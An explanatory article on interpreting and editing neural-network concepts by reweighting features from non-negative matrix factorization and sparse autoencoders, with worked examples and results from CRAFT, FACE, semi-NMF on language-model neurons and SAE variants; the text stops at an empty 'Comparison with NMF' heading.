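# Interpreting and editing concepts by reweighting features in sparse decompositions of neural activations

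## Activations, features and concepts

Feature reweighting is a technique for reading and editing what a neural network represents internally. It belongs to interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs. A network turns every photograph or sentence it processes into long lists of numbers, called activations, that mean little to a person. Researchers therefore split each list into a few components, called features, from a large learned set. People can often name these features. A concept such as "dog in a park" becomes a set of features with a weight on each, and raising or lowering a weight should change what the concept contains.

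The components come from non-negative matrix factorization, which splits a table of activations into two simpler tables, or from sparse autoencoders, which are small auxiliary networks that learn to rebuild activations from a few parts. Both methods rely on an assumption about how networks store information, which holds well in some cases and fails in others.

### Activations and neurons

Each layer of a neural network takes numbers from earlier layers and computes new ones. An *activation* is the vector, or ordered list of numbers, that one layer computes for one piece of input. In a language model, the piece is usually a token (a word or part of one). In an image model, it is a patch of the image or the whole image. Each position in the vector is a *neuron*, and the number at that position is the strength of the neuron's response. Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google, has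 239,616 neurons in its MLP blocks, which transform each token separately (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, 2026).

Interpreting an activation one neuron at a time works for some neurons, but others respond to several unrelated things. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, described neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves at one particular angle. Another neuron in the same network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images generated to excite it show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so it isn't responding to a subtle shape common to all three. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron in a small one-layer language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

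Researchers call a neuron *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more things than it has neurons by giving each thing its own pattern across many neurons. For example, InceptionV1 has a fairly clean car-detecting neuron at one layer, but the next layer spreads the car information over neurons that mostly detect dogs. This causes few problems as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together. Superposition is possible because a space with *n* dimensions has room for exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions, even though at most *n* can be exactly perpendicular. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that the number of items a network can store this way remains exponential even if the rest of the network can read them only by linear operations.

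Superposition is probably not the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues give a toy case with one on/off neuron and four equally common inputs, A to D, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model gets A right and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, although nothing here is in superposition. A survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, partly because polysemantic neurons can have other causes.

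Neurons can also be useful units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the smallest set of units in Llama 3.1 8B that accounts for its choice of verb form ("the parents *are*", "the parent *is*"). About 200 MLP neurons accounted for it almost perfectly, a set as small as the one they found using sparse-autoencoder features. The set was this small in large part because they measured neurons inside the MLP block, where a nonlinear function acts on each one separately, instead of at the block's output. Although few neurons control this behaviour, each can still have other meanings in other contexts.

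### Directions

If one thing is represented across many neurons, the natural unit to study is the pattern across them. A *direction* is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, or equivalently an arrow in the space whose axes are the neurons. A single neuron is the special case with all the weight on one axis. In some parts of a network, single neurons have no special status. Barez and colleagues explain that the residual stream of a language model, the running total to which every layer adds its output, contains no operation that singles out individual axes. There is therefore little reason to expect meanings to line up with those axes.

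The *linear representation assumption* holds that a network represents a concept as a direction. If so, one can measure how much of the concept is present by projecting the activation onto that direction, and add or remove the concept by adding or subtracting a multiple of that direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which all features are linear, from a weak version, in which some are.

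The strong version is almost certainly false for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reaches this conclusion, and the counterexamples Lee and colleagues collect support it. For example, in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lie around a circle. A circle needs two dimensions, so an edit has to change two coordinates together to turn Monday into Tuesday and then into Wednesday, which no single weight can do.

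The weak version has plenty of support, but whether it holds for a concept depends on how the researcher defines that concept. Lee and colleagues give the example of OthelloGPT, a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers that predicted whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate. Accuracy rose to 99 per cent, with no change to the network, when they instead predicted whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is meaningful only for a stated model, layer, definition and dataset. The same caution applies to any edit that relies on such a claim.

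### The dictionary equation

Suppose a layer's activations are, at least roughly, sums of meaningful directions. Then one can try to learn the directions from data and write each activation in terms of them:

x = b + c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + cₘdₘ + e

Here x is the activation. Each dᵢ is a *feature*, an entry in the learned *dictionary* with its own direction, usually scaled to length one. The numbers c₁ to cₘ are the *code*, which gives the strength of each feature in this activation. The term b is the same for every input, and many factorization methods leave it out. The last term, e, is the *reconstruction error*, the difference between x and its reconstruction.

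Anyone editing the code has to decide how to handle e, even though many papers omit it and write "approximately equal". In its experiments on Gemma 2 2B, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* computes the error on the original input, holds it fixed and adds it back, so that the network with the dictionary inserted gives exactly its original outputs until someone changes the code. The edit therefore cannot change any information contained in e. Arora and colleagues give these uninterpretable error terms as one reason to prefer neurons.

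Sparsity, the requirement that most code entries be zero, drastically reduces the number of possible solutions to the equation. Bricken and colleagues focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features for a layer of 512 neurons. That gives 512 equations in 4,096 unknowns, so without sparsity, infinitely many codes would in general rebuild the same activation. Sparsity also fits the data because, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) write in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, a whole dataset may span a great many concepts while one sentence or image contains very few.

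Non-negativity, the rule that code entries cannot fall below zero, stops features from cancelling one another. With negative entries, the code for a dog on a pavement might combine a positive entry for "dog on a lawn" with a negative entry for "lawn", and a person inspecting it would find a lawn in a picture that has none. With a non-negative code, features can only add to the activation, so setting a positive entry to zero removes something that was there. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, chose a factorization of language-model activations for this reason. They constrain only the code and let the features contain negative numbers, since the activations do.

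Sparsity and non-negativity are separate properties of a code, since a non-negative code can have mostly nonzero entries and a sparse code can have negative ones. Methods designed to produce interpretable parts usually impose both.

### Two senses of "weighted combination"

An invented layer with four neurons shows how the pieces fit. Let its dictionary include three features:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
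|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| grass | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| leash | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Each row is a weighted combination of neurons. Neurons 2 and 3 are polysemantic, since each takes part in two features.

We can write the concept "dog in a park" as 5 × dog + 3 × grass + 2 × leash, a weighted combination of features in which 5, 3 and 2 are the *concept weights*. Multiplying out gives the vector (4.0, 4.8, 3.6, 1.6). Setting the grass weight to zero gives (4.0, 3.0, 1.2, 1.6), which contains only the dog and the leash. No operation on a single neuron does the same. Switching off neuron 2 would remove part of the grass, but also much of the dog, and the grass in neuron 3 would remain.

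Concept weights look like codes, but a code describes a single activation. The code for a photograph of a dog running loose might have 6 for dog, 2 for grass and 0 for leash. The concept weights describe what "dog in a park" consists of in general.

Real networks show structure at both levels, neurons within features and features within concepts. Studying Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, Shafran and colleagues found that features for related things, such as weekdays, share a core group of neurons, and each also has a few neurons of its own. When they factorized the features themselves, narrow ones such as JavaScript and Python combined into a broader one for programming. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes a similar pattern in sparse autoencoders, where groups of features that tend to be active together may stand for different aspects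 of one concept.

Papers do not consistently distinguish features from concepts. Those on matrix factorization often call each component a concept, as in *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) and the work on image models in Fel's thesis *Sparks of Explainability* (2024). Peng and colleagues use "feature" for a number, the response of one unit, and "concept" for the description in words that goes with it. Barez and colleagues use "feature" for any geometric structure tied to a concept, including curved ones. From here on, a feature is one dictionary entry with its direction, and a concept is a weighted set of one or more features, even where the original paper used the words differently.

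### Concept vectors

People used directions to represent concepts well before they had dictionaries to decompose those directions. A *concept vector* is a single direction that represents a concept, whatever method produced it. The weighted sum (4.0, 4.8, 3.6, 1.6) is an example. The more common methods use two sets of examples, one with the concept and one without, and don't need a dictionary.

The older recipe, from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The classifier draws a flat boundary between the sets, and the concept vector is the arrow perpendicular to it. The other recipe subtracts averages:

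v = (mean activation with the concept) − (mean activation without it)

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) uses this formula at the last token before a language model's answer to get directions for "valid" and "plausible".

The two recipes can give different vectors. Suppose neuron A responds to dogs and to bright light, while neuron B responds only to bright light. The best classifier subtracts B from A to cancel the effect of lighting, so its vector has a negative entry for B even though dogs don't affect B. This vector works for detecting dogs, but adding it as an edit would wrongly lower B. The difference of averages has an entry close to zero for B, provided the lighting is similar in both sets.

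Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, tested this on the image-classification network VGG16, using the same images with and without the concept, such as a timestamp added to photographs of skin lesions. The averaged direction was closer to the true one at every convolutional layer, but the classifier's direction separated the two sets of images better.

Neither recipe prevents a vector from capturing content that reliably accompanies the concept. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained classifiers for 148 kinds of object on activations from ResNet50, another image network. They then collected images that each classifier had wrongly identified as containing its object, and trained a second classifier with these images in place of the real examples. Although none of its training images contained the object, the second classifier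 detected it with 74 per cent accuracy on average, compared with 81 per cent for the ordinary classifier and 50 per cent for guessing. A good accuracy score is therefore weak evidence that a vector captures the intended concept.

In the invented example, if the dog photographs were taken mostly in parks, the "dog" vector would have grass in it. The user couldn't see this from the vector alone, because it is just four unlabeled numbers. Rewriting the vector as a set of weighted features shows the grass as a separate feature, whose weight the user can set to zero.

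### Questions an edit raises

Setting the grass weight to zero is easy, but only an experiment can show whether the network then represents a dog without a lawn. Some information about the grass may remain in the reconstruction error or in another feature that nobody changed. Barez and colleagues similarly point out that a direction that steers a language model towards or away from refusing a request may not be the only place where the model represents refusal.

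The edit may also change things it wasn't meant to change. The dog and grass directions overlap because both use neuron 2. A later layer that measures "dog" by projecting onto the dog direction would compute 6.08 before the edit and 5.0 after it, even though the dog weight stayed at 5. Whether this drop matters depends on how the rest of the network uses the value.

An intervention that works on one set of park photographs may not work on a photograph of a dog on a football pitch, or on one where grass is the main subject. Interventions often fail to transfer to new settings, and only testing in the new setting can show whether they work there.

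Whether a concept has its own feature also depends on the size of the dictionary. A larger dictionary might split grass into separate features for lawn, meadow and artificial turf, so zeroing one would leave the others in place. A smaller one might combine dogs and grass into a single feature, leaving no separate grass weight to remove.

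## Building features by non-negative matrix factorization

*Non-negative matrix factorization* (NMF) learns a dictionary and the codes for a set of activations together. The activations go into a table A, one per row, and NMF approximates this table by the product of two smaller ones, U and W. Each row of U is the code for one activation, and each column of W is one feature:

minimise ½‖A − UWᵀ‖² subject to U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0

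The squared double bars stand for the sum of the squares of all entries. NMF therefore minimizes the total squared reconstruction error without using negative numbers in either table. The user chooses the number of features in advance. The factorization is the dictionary equation for many activations at once, without the constant term b.

Finding the best pair of tables is NP-hard in general (no known method does it quickly for every input), and different pairs may fit equally well, according to *A Provably-Correct and Robust Convex Model for Smooth Separable NMF* (2025). In practice, programs start from a guess and then alternate between improving U with W fixed and improving W with U fixed.

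### Why the features come out as parts

Suppose neuron 1 responds to dogs and neuron 2 to grass, and three photographs give the activations (4, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 2). Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to compress such data, first subtracts the average, (2, 2). A single direction, (1, −1), is then enough to describe all three photographs, but it means "more dog and less grass", which is a contrast and not something a photograph can contain.

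NMF can't use that direction. To rebuild (4, 0) exactly, every feature it uses must have a zero for neuron 2, because nothing could cancel a positive value there. One feature must therefore be a multiple of (1, 0), and by the same argument another must be a multiple of (0, 1). Zeros in the activations force zeros in the features, so dog and grass get separate features. *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk, 2018) preferred NMF to PCA because individual components are hard to interpret when positive and negative entries cancel.

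The argument holds only if some photographs lack grass and some lack dogs. If the activations were (3, 1) and (1, 3), these two mixtures would serve as features as well as dog and grass alone. NMF also tends to produce sparse tables because it has many zeros to match, but Barez and colleagues point out that its objective contains no term that rewards sparsity.

### Coding a new input

Once W is fixed, *non-negative least squares* computes the code for a new activation x by finding the non-negative numbers u that minimise ‖x − Wu‖². With the dictionary of dog, grass and leash from the previous section, ordinary least squares gives the activation (4.0, 4.8, 1.0, 0) a code of about 5.4 for dog, 1.9 for grass and −0.3 for leash. A negative amount of leash has no sensible meaning. Non-negative least squares gives 5.5, 1.7 and 0. The dog and grass entries also change, so the result differs from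 replacing −0.3 with zero. The constraint makes the reconstruction somewhat less accurate, because a negative leash entry can no longer correct errors from the other features.

### Factorizing image models

NMF needs activations without negative entries. Many image networks produce these because they use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Collins and colleagues applied NMF to convolutional networks, which compute one activation for each position in a grid at each layer. They stacked the activations from every position in every image into one table and factorized it. Each feature then has a code entry for each position, and arranging these entries on the grid gives a heat map of where the feature occurs.

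The number of features set the level of detail in tests on photographs of a gymnast, using the network VGG-19. A single feature covered most of her body. Two separated her midsection from her limbs, three separated her arms from her legs, and a fourth picked out the beam. The method found parts in sets of as few as five images, and in pictures of the Taj Mahal, which was not among the classes the network had learned. The heat maps were coarse, and Collins and colleagues warn that a single feature may highlight the background instead of the object.

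They judged the features by how well the heat maps matched regions that people had outlined. A feature can pass this test even if the network's predictions don't depend on it. In *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) therefore fed the reconstructed activations back into the network and compared the resulting predictions with the original ones. An earlier method, ACE, had grouped image segments into clusters, from which it was hard to reconstruct a prediction.

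They worked mainly at the last convolutional layer of ResNet50. After this layer, the network only averages over positions and applies a linear function, so the score for a class splits exactly into a sum:

score = ū₁(w₁·g) + … + ūᵣ(wᵣ·g) + error term + constant

Here ūⱼ is the average code entry for feature j, wⱼ is the feature's direction, and g contains the classifier's weights for the class. Setting feature j to zero lowers the score by exactly ūⱼ(wⱼ·g). At earlier layers, a feature's effect varies from image to image, and Zhang and colleagues could only estimate an average.

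Each class was factorized separately, with 5 to 50 features. PCA preserved the predictions best, NMF came close, and clustering did worst. With 30 or more NMF or PCA features, replacing the end of the network with the approximation would reduce accuracy by 2 to 5 per cent.

People found the PCA features much harder to recognise. Zhang and colleagues showed 157 participants an image with one feature highlighted and asked which of five sets of example images showed the same thing, so guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

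| Network and images | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, everyday objects | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, everyday objects | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF's lead over PCA was statistically significant in all three cases, but its lead over clustering was significant only for Inception-V3. The argument for NMF is therefore that it nearly matches PCA on fidelity and at least matches clustering on readability.

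### Crops and repeated factorization

In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) objected that factorizing single positions ties features to places, so that grass at the top of an image counts as different from grass at the bottom. The factorization itself doesn't require this because, as Collins and colleagues note, shuffling the rows of the table doesn't affect the result. But a network might still represent grass differently near an edge, and a single position may be too small a unit for something as large as a chainsaw.

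CRAFT uses crops instead. For a given class, Fel and colleagues collect the images that the network assigns to it, including misclassified ones, because they want to explain the network's behaviour rather than the labels. They cut out random regions, enlarge them to full size and run them through the network. They average each crop's activations over positions to get one vector, and use NMF to factorize the table of these vectors. Unlike the irregular segments in ACE, crops don't need their surroundings filled in with an artificial value, and they resemble the images that many networks see in training. CRAFT then codes whole images using non-negative least squares.

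For the class "chain saw" in a version of ResNet50, the features seemed to show the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. The last four are typical surroundings rather than parts of a chainsaw. ResNet50 also classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. The two most influential features were dirt and ski pants, which are both common in pictures of people shovelling.

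Some features remain hard to interpret because the last layers of a classifier merge everything that belongs to one class. Fel and colleagues handle such a feature by factorizing again at an earlier layer:

1. They take the 10 per cent of crops with the highest code entries for the feature.
2. They compute the activations of these crops at an earlier layer, where the network has not yet merged their contents.
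3. They factorize the new activations, which gives several narrower features.

Repeating the steps builds a hierarchy of features for each class. The narrower features belong to a different layer, so they have to be edited there. Fel and colleagues also measured how much each feature matters to the prediction.

### Keeping the predictions intact

A reconstruction can be close to the original activation and still lead to a different prediction. If the classifier is linear, a reconstruction error δ changes the class scores by the classifier's weights times δ. A small error may therefore change the prediction if it lies along a direction with large weights, even though a large error in another direction may have no effect. The NMF objective penalizes errors of the same size equally, whatever their direction.

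Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, demonstrated the problem on ResNet-34. They started with images that the network classified correctly and replaced the activations with reconstructions. With CRAFT's features, accuracy on the class "Train" fell from 100 to 40 per cent. FACE adds a second term to the objective:

½‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ · KL(h(A) ‖ h(UWᵀ))

The function h is the rest of the network, including the step that turns scores into probabilities. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero if they are identical. λ sets how much the predictions count relative to the reconstruction error. The usual update rules for NMF no longer apply, so Bhusal and colleagues take a small step downhill on the objective and then set any negative entries to zero.

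With 25 features per class, the reconstructions kept accuracy at 100 per cent in every class shown for ResNet-34. FACE preserved the full set of probabilities better than CRAFT, but the size of the improvement varied. The average divergence was 0.240 for CRAFT and 0.220 for FACE on ImageNet photographs of everyday objects, and 0.110 for CRAFT and 0.021 for FACE on photographs of faces. A dictionary that rebuilds activations more accurately does not always preserve the classifier's probabilities better. On ImageNet, the older method of Zhang and colleagues had the smallest squared error of the three, 0.296 against 0.451 for CRAFT and 0.497 for FACE, but the largest divergence, 0.359.

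Pinsker's inequality guarantees that the absolute differences in probability, summed over all classes, are at most √(2 · KL), where KL is the divergence. For FACE on ImageNet, this limits the average total to about 0.66, which is a loose bound because the maximum possible is 2. On the faces, the limit is about 0.2.

The extra term also constrains only the full reconstruction, with every feature at its original strength. Bhusal and colleagues argue that it makes the predictions respond almost linearly to small changes in the code, but the inequality doesn't cover an edited code. Two features could together preserve a prediction and still divide the content so that neither is useful to edit. FACE also handles only one class at a time. Bhusal and colleagues designed it for convolutional networks and haven't tested whether people can interpret its features. They found that λ needs tuning for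 each dataset, since very large values made the features less faithful on ImageNet.

### Activations with negative entries

NMF requires non-negative data, because a product of two non-negative tables can't contain a negative entry, but most transformer activations include negative numbers. One solution is to change the network. *COCKATIEL* (Jourdan, Picard and colleagues, 2023) inserted a ReLU into the part of the language model RoBERTa that makes the final classification, fine-tuned the model and applied NMF there.

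They trained the model to predict whether a beer review was positive overall, then compared its features with passages that people had marked as being about appearance, aroma, palate or taste. For each aspect, they chose the best-matching of 20 features. These features located the passages with an average F1 score (a combined measure of precision and completeness, out of 100) of 47, against 40.9 for the best competing method. The score is optimistic because they used the marked passages to choose the features. The main drawback of this approach is that it explains only one layer near the output, in a model altered for the purpose.

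The other solution is *semi-non-negative matrix factorization* (semi-NMF), which keeps the codes non-negative but allows negative entries in the features. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) uses ordinary NMF for ResNets and semi-NMF for vision transformers. Barez and colleagues trace the idea in language models to a 2021 factorization of activations from BERT, an early transformer.

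The relaxation weakens the argument that features will represent parts, because a zero in an activation no longer forces zeros in the features. A negative entry in one feature can cancel a positive entry in another. The non-negative code still means that features are only added, but something else has to keep each feature narrow.

### Factorizing groups of neurons

Shafran and colleagues do this by limiting each feature to a small group of neurons. They apply semi-NMF to neurons inside the MLP blocks of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small. Their main experiments used 200 sentences written by GPT-4o-mini, ten for each of 20 concepts. Every token gives one row of A.

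The algorithm starts with random numbers in both tables and repeats a cycle of updates.

**Updating the features.** With U fixed, the best W is the solution of an ordinary least-squares problem, because the features have no sign constraint. A formula gives it in one step:

W ← AᵀU(UᵀU + λI)⁻¹

I is the identity matrix, and λ is now a small constant that keeps the calculation stable when two features have nearly identical codes.

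**Updating the codes.** With W fixed, the algorithm multiplies each entry of U by a non-negative factor:

U ← U ⊙ √( ([AW]₊ + U[WᵀW]₋) / ([AW]₋ + U[WᵀW]₊) )

The multiplication ⊙, the division and the square root all work entry by entry. [X]₊ keeps the positive entries of X and sets the rest to zero, while [X]₋ keeps the absolute values of the negative entries and sets the rest to zero. The numerator contains the terms that increase a code entry, and the denominator contains the terms that decrease it. If raising an entry would reduce the error, the factor is above 1 and the entry grows. An entry that starts positive can shrink to zero but cannot become negative.

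The simplest case has one neuron with an activation of 4 and one feature of size 1. Starting from 1, the code entry goes to 2, 2.83, 3.36 and on towards 4. If the activation were −4, the numerator would be zero and the code entry would become zero after one step, since the feature can't be subtracted.

In each feature, the algorithm keeps the 1 per cent of entries with the largest absolute values and sets the others to zero. One layer of Gemma 2 2B has 9,216 MLP neurons, so each feature involves about 92 of them. For the smaller GPT-2, Shafran and colleagues keep 5 per cent. The algorithm then rescales each feature and its code entries without changing their product, and repeats the cycle. On Llama 3.1 8B, it took about 3,300 cycles on average to converge, or about 1,500 when it started from clustering, with similar results.

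The 1 per cent setting, which Shafran and colleagues call the best, is best mainly for steering. For detecting concepts in Llama, keeping 10 per cent scored higher at four of the six layers they tested, although the differences were small compared with the spread between features.

**Mapping to the residual stream.** Each MLP neuron j has a fixed output vector vⱼ, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. A feature with entries w₁, w₂ and so on therefore adds

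f = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

to the residual stream. This gives two views of each feature: a short list of neurons, and the direction in which they jointly push the model's running total. Raising the feature's code entry by 2 adds exactly 2f to the block's output. The effect on later layers is not so simple.

### Do the features detect concepts?

To test the features, Shafran and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini describe each one from the tokens with the highest code entries. The model then wrote five new sentences that fitted the description and five unrelated ones. For each sentence, the researchers measured how similar each token's activation was in direction to the feature, and kept the highest value. They averaged these values within each group of five. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the first group's average to the second's, so a positive score means that the feature responded more strongly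 to the sentences about its concept.

With dictionaries of 100 features, more than 75 per cent of the features scored above zero across the layers tested in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, with similar trends in GPT-2 Small. A positive score is weak evidence, since it requires only slightly higher similarity for the matching sentences, and a feature with a meaningless description would get one about half the time. The average scores are more informative, and in Llama they ranged from 2.99 at the first layer to 0.48 at the last. If the logarithms are natural, the similarity was about 20 times as high for the matching sentences at the first layer and 1.6 times as high at the last.

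The scores were comparable to or better than those of large public sparse autoencoders. They were also better than those of small autoencoders with 100 features trained on the same 200 sentences, but Shafran and colleagues had trouble training the small autoencoders because many features either responded to too many inputs or stopped responding.

### Merging weekdays

CRAFT breaks features into narrower ones by moving to an earlier layer. Shafran and colleagues instead build broader features within a single layer by factorizing the features themselves. They began with 200 sentences about units of time and 400 features from GPT-2 Small. Treating these features as data, they approximated them with 200 features, then 100, then 50. They then adjusted all the levels together to reduce the error in rebuilding the original activations.

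The tables of codes show which broad features help rebuild which narrow ones, and linking the strongest pairs gives a tree. Features for single days linked to features for the middle or end of the week, which in turn linked to one for days of the week in general. One of the intermediate features responded to Saturday, Sunday and the word "weekend". A days-of-the-week concept built from such features would have a weekend part with its own weight. Shafran and colleagues also tested the effects of edits by amplifying the underlying neurons and checking which days the model then favoured. The tree shows which days group together but not their order, which the circle described earlier captures.

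Shafran and colleagues used a broader set of 873 sentences to check whether such trees reflect how the model works. For each broad feature, they listed the 50 tokens it promoted most when amplified, and calculated what share of the tokens promoted by its narrower features were among them. The average was 46 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B and 37 per cent in Gemma 2 2B, compared with 5 and 0 per cent for unrelated features. They see this as strong evidence that the hierarchy belongs to the model and is not an artefact of the factorization. But the comparison with unrelated features favours this conclusion, because the method rebuilds narrow features out of broad ones. Linked features therefore point in similar directions by construction, which would by itself produce some overlap in their effects.

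### The size of the dictionary

The benchmarks by Shafran and colleagues used fewer than 500 features, far fewer than the neurons in a layer, whereas the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues focused on had eight features per neuron. If superposition packs more features into a layer than it has neurons, a few hundred learned features can't cover them all. The learned features can only describe the data that went into the table, such as 200 sentences about time or crops of chainsaws. The "grass" features in two dictionaries learned from different data are therefore separate features and may differ in direction.

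Detection scores generally rose as the number of features grew from 100 to 400, but at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B they fell, possibly because the data contained fewer concepts than the dictionary had features. Shafran and colleagues write that larger dictionaries would require more engineering. In a November 2026 review of the field, Barez and colleagues still found few systematic comparisons with sparse autoencoders at large scale.

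Members of the same group, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), have since scaled up with a different method. In *From Directions to Regions*, they divided the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B into as many as 32,000 regions, using 100 million activations for each dictionary. The method describes an activation by the regions it belongs to and its position along ten directions within each region. Those positions can be negative, so the codes are no longer purely additive, which was the property that made semi-NMF attractive for editing.

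## Building features with sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* produces additive codes, as semi-NMF does, but with far larger dictionaries. It is a small neural network in which an *encoder* computes a code from an activation and a *decoder* rebuilds the activation from the code. Researchers train it on activations collected from another network, which they leave unchanged.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

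The basic design has one equation for each part:

c = ReLU(E(x − b) + a)

x̂ = Dc + b

Here x is the activation, c is its code and x̂ is the reconstruction. The columns of D are the features, so the second line is the dictionary equation without its error term. Each row of E is a direction that the encoder compares with the activation to compute one code entry. The vector a contains an adjustable offset for each feature. ReLU keeps the code non-negative.

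Training adjusts E, D, a and b to make this loss as small as possible on average:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₘ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the *L1 penalty*, pushes code entries towards zero, and λ sets its strength. Counting the nonzero entries would measure sparsity more directly, but the count stays the same when a nonzero entry changes slightly, so it gives no gradient for training. The features must have length one. Otherwise, training could halve every code entry and double every feature, which would reduce the penalty without making the code sparser.

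The L1 penalty also makes features look weaker than they are, an effect called *shrinkage*. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a single feature, an activation of 1 and a penalty weight λ of 1. If the feature's coefficient is c, the loss is (1 − c)² + c, which is smallest at c = ½, although c = 1 would reconstruct the activation exactly. The other half ends up in the reconstruction error, so setting c to zero and adding the error back removes only half of the activation.

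The encoder detects which features are present and estimates their strength, but only detection needs a sparsity penalty. Rajamanoharan and colleagues separated these two tasks in a *gated* autoencoder. On language models of up to 7 billion parameters, it needed about half as many active features as the basic design to reconstruct activations about as accurately.

### TopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka

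Two other designs avoid shrinkage by replacing ReLU with a stricter rule. *TopK* keeps the k largest encoder outputs for each activation and sets the rest to zero. *JumpReLU* learns a threshold for each feature and keeps any output above it at full strength. Suppose the encoder outputs for four features are 3.0, 1.2, 0.4 and −0.5:

| Rule | Resulting code |
|---|---|
| ReLU | 3.0, 1.2, 0.4, 0 |
| TopK with k = 2 | 3.0, 1.2, 0, 0 |
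| JumpReLU with thresholds 0.5, 1.5, 0.3, 0.5 | 3.0, 0, 0.4, 0 |

TopK is easy to tune because the user sets the sparsity directly, commonly with k between 32 and 150. But it allows as many features for a picture of a blank wall as for one of a crowded street, and a feature can drop out of the code just because others became stronger. During training, *BatchTopK* limits the total number of active features across a batch instead of limiting each input separately, so complicated inputs can use more features.

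*Matryoshka* training nests dictionaries inside one another. A small first group of features has to rebuild the activation alone, and so does each larger group that contains it. This encourages broad features in the first group and narrow ones among those added later. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that this design did best on a measure of whether each feature has a single meaning.

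No activation rule is best for everything. According to Barez and colleagues, JumpReLU gives the best reported reconstructions at a given sparsity, but better reconstruction does not reliably improve results on practical tasks. They also warn that 10 to 50 per cent of the features in a poorly tuned dictionary may be *dead*, meaning they almost never activate.

### Why edits use the decoder

An encoder that measures a feature by projecting onto the feature's own direction gives wrong values when features overlap. In the invented dictionary, projecting "dog in a park" onto the dog direction gave 6.08 instead of 5. The direction (0.962, 0.384, −0.288, 0.216) gives exactly 5, because its dot product with the dog feature is 1 and its dot products with grass and leash are 0.

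This direction is good for detecting dogs, but adding it to the activation is a bad way to add more dog, because it has a negative entry for neuron 3 and a positive entry for neuron 4, and the dog feature uses neither. The right vector to add is the dog feature itself, which is a column of the decoder. This follows from the decoder equation, since raising cᵢ by 2 changes the reconstruction by 2dᵢ regardless of the encoder. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) likewise treats the encoder as a set of detectors and takes the features from the decoder. The difference between encoder and decoder directions is similar to the earlier one between a classifier's direction and a difference of averages.

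A feature's two directions can coincide if all features are perpendicular to each other, but in practice the features are not. Researchers compare the two directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reported an average of 0.57 for text embeddings, with lower values for features that had close neighbours in the dictionary. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) reported an average of about 0.8 for Gemma 2 9B, falling to about 0.55 in early layers. The values for Llama 3.1 8B were well below those for Gemma.

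The encoder can also fail when the decoder is right. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes features that have the correct decoder direction but almost never activate, because TopK usually selects other features instead. Comparing decoder directions with known ones can't reveal this problem.

A code entry also depends on the activation's length, not just its content. The encoder multiplies the activation by a direction, so, apart from the offsets, doubling the activation's length doubles the result. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) argue that this wastes features on detecting length, which the language model has already discarded by rescaling its activations. They learned the strength of this dependence during training, and for every feature it was at most half the usual strength. With equally good reconstructions, the new features matched recognisable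 concepts far more often, though the advantage did not hold for every task or layer.

### Comparison with NMF

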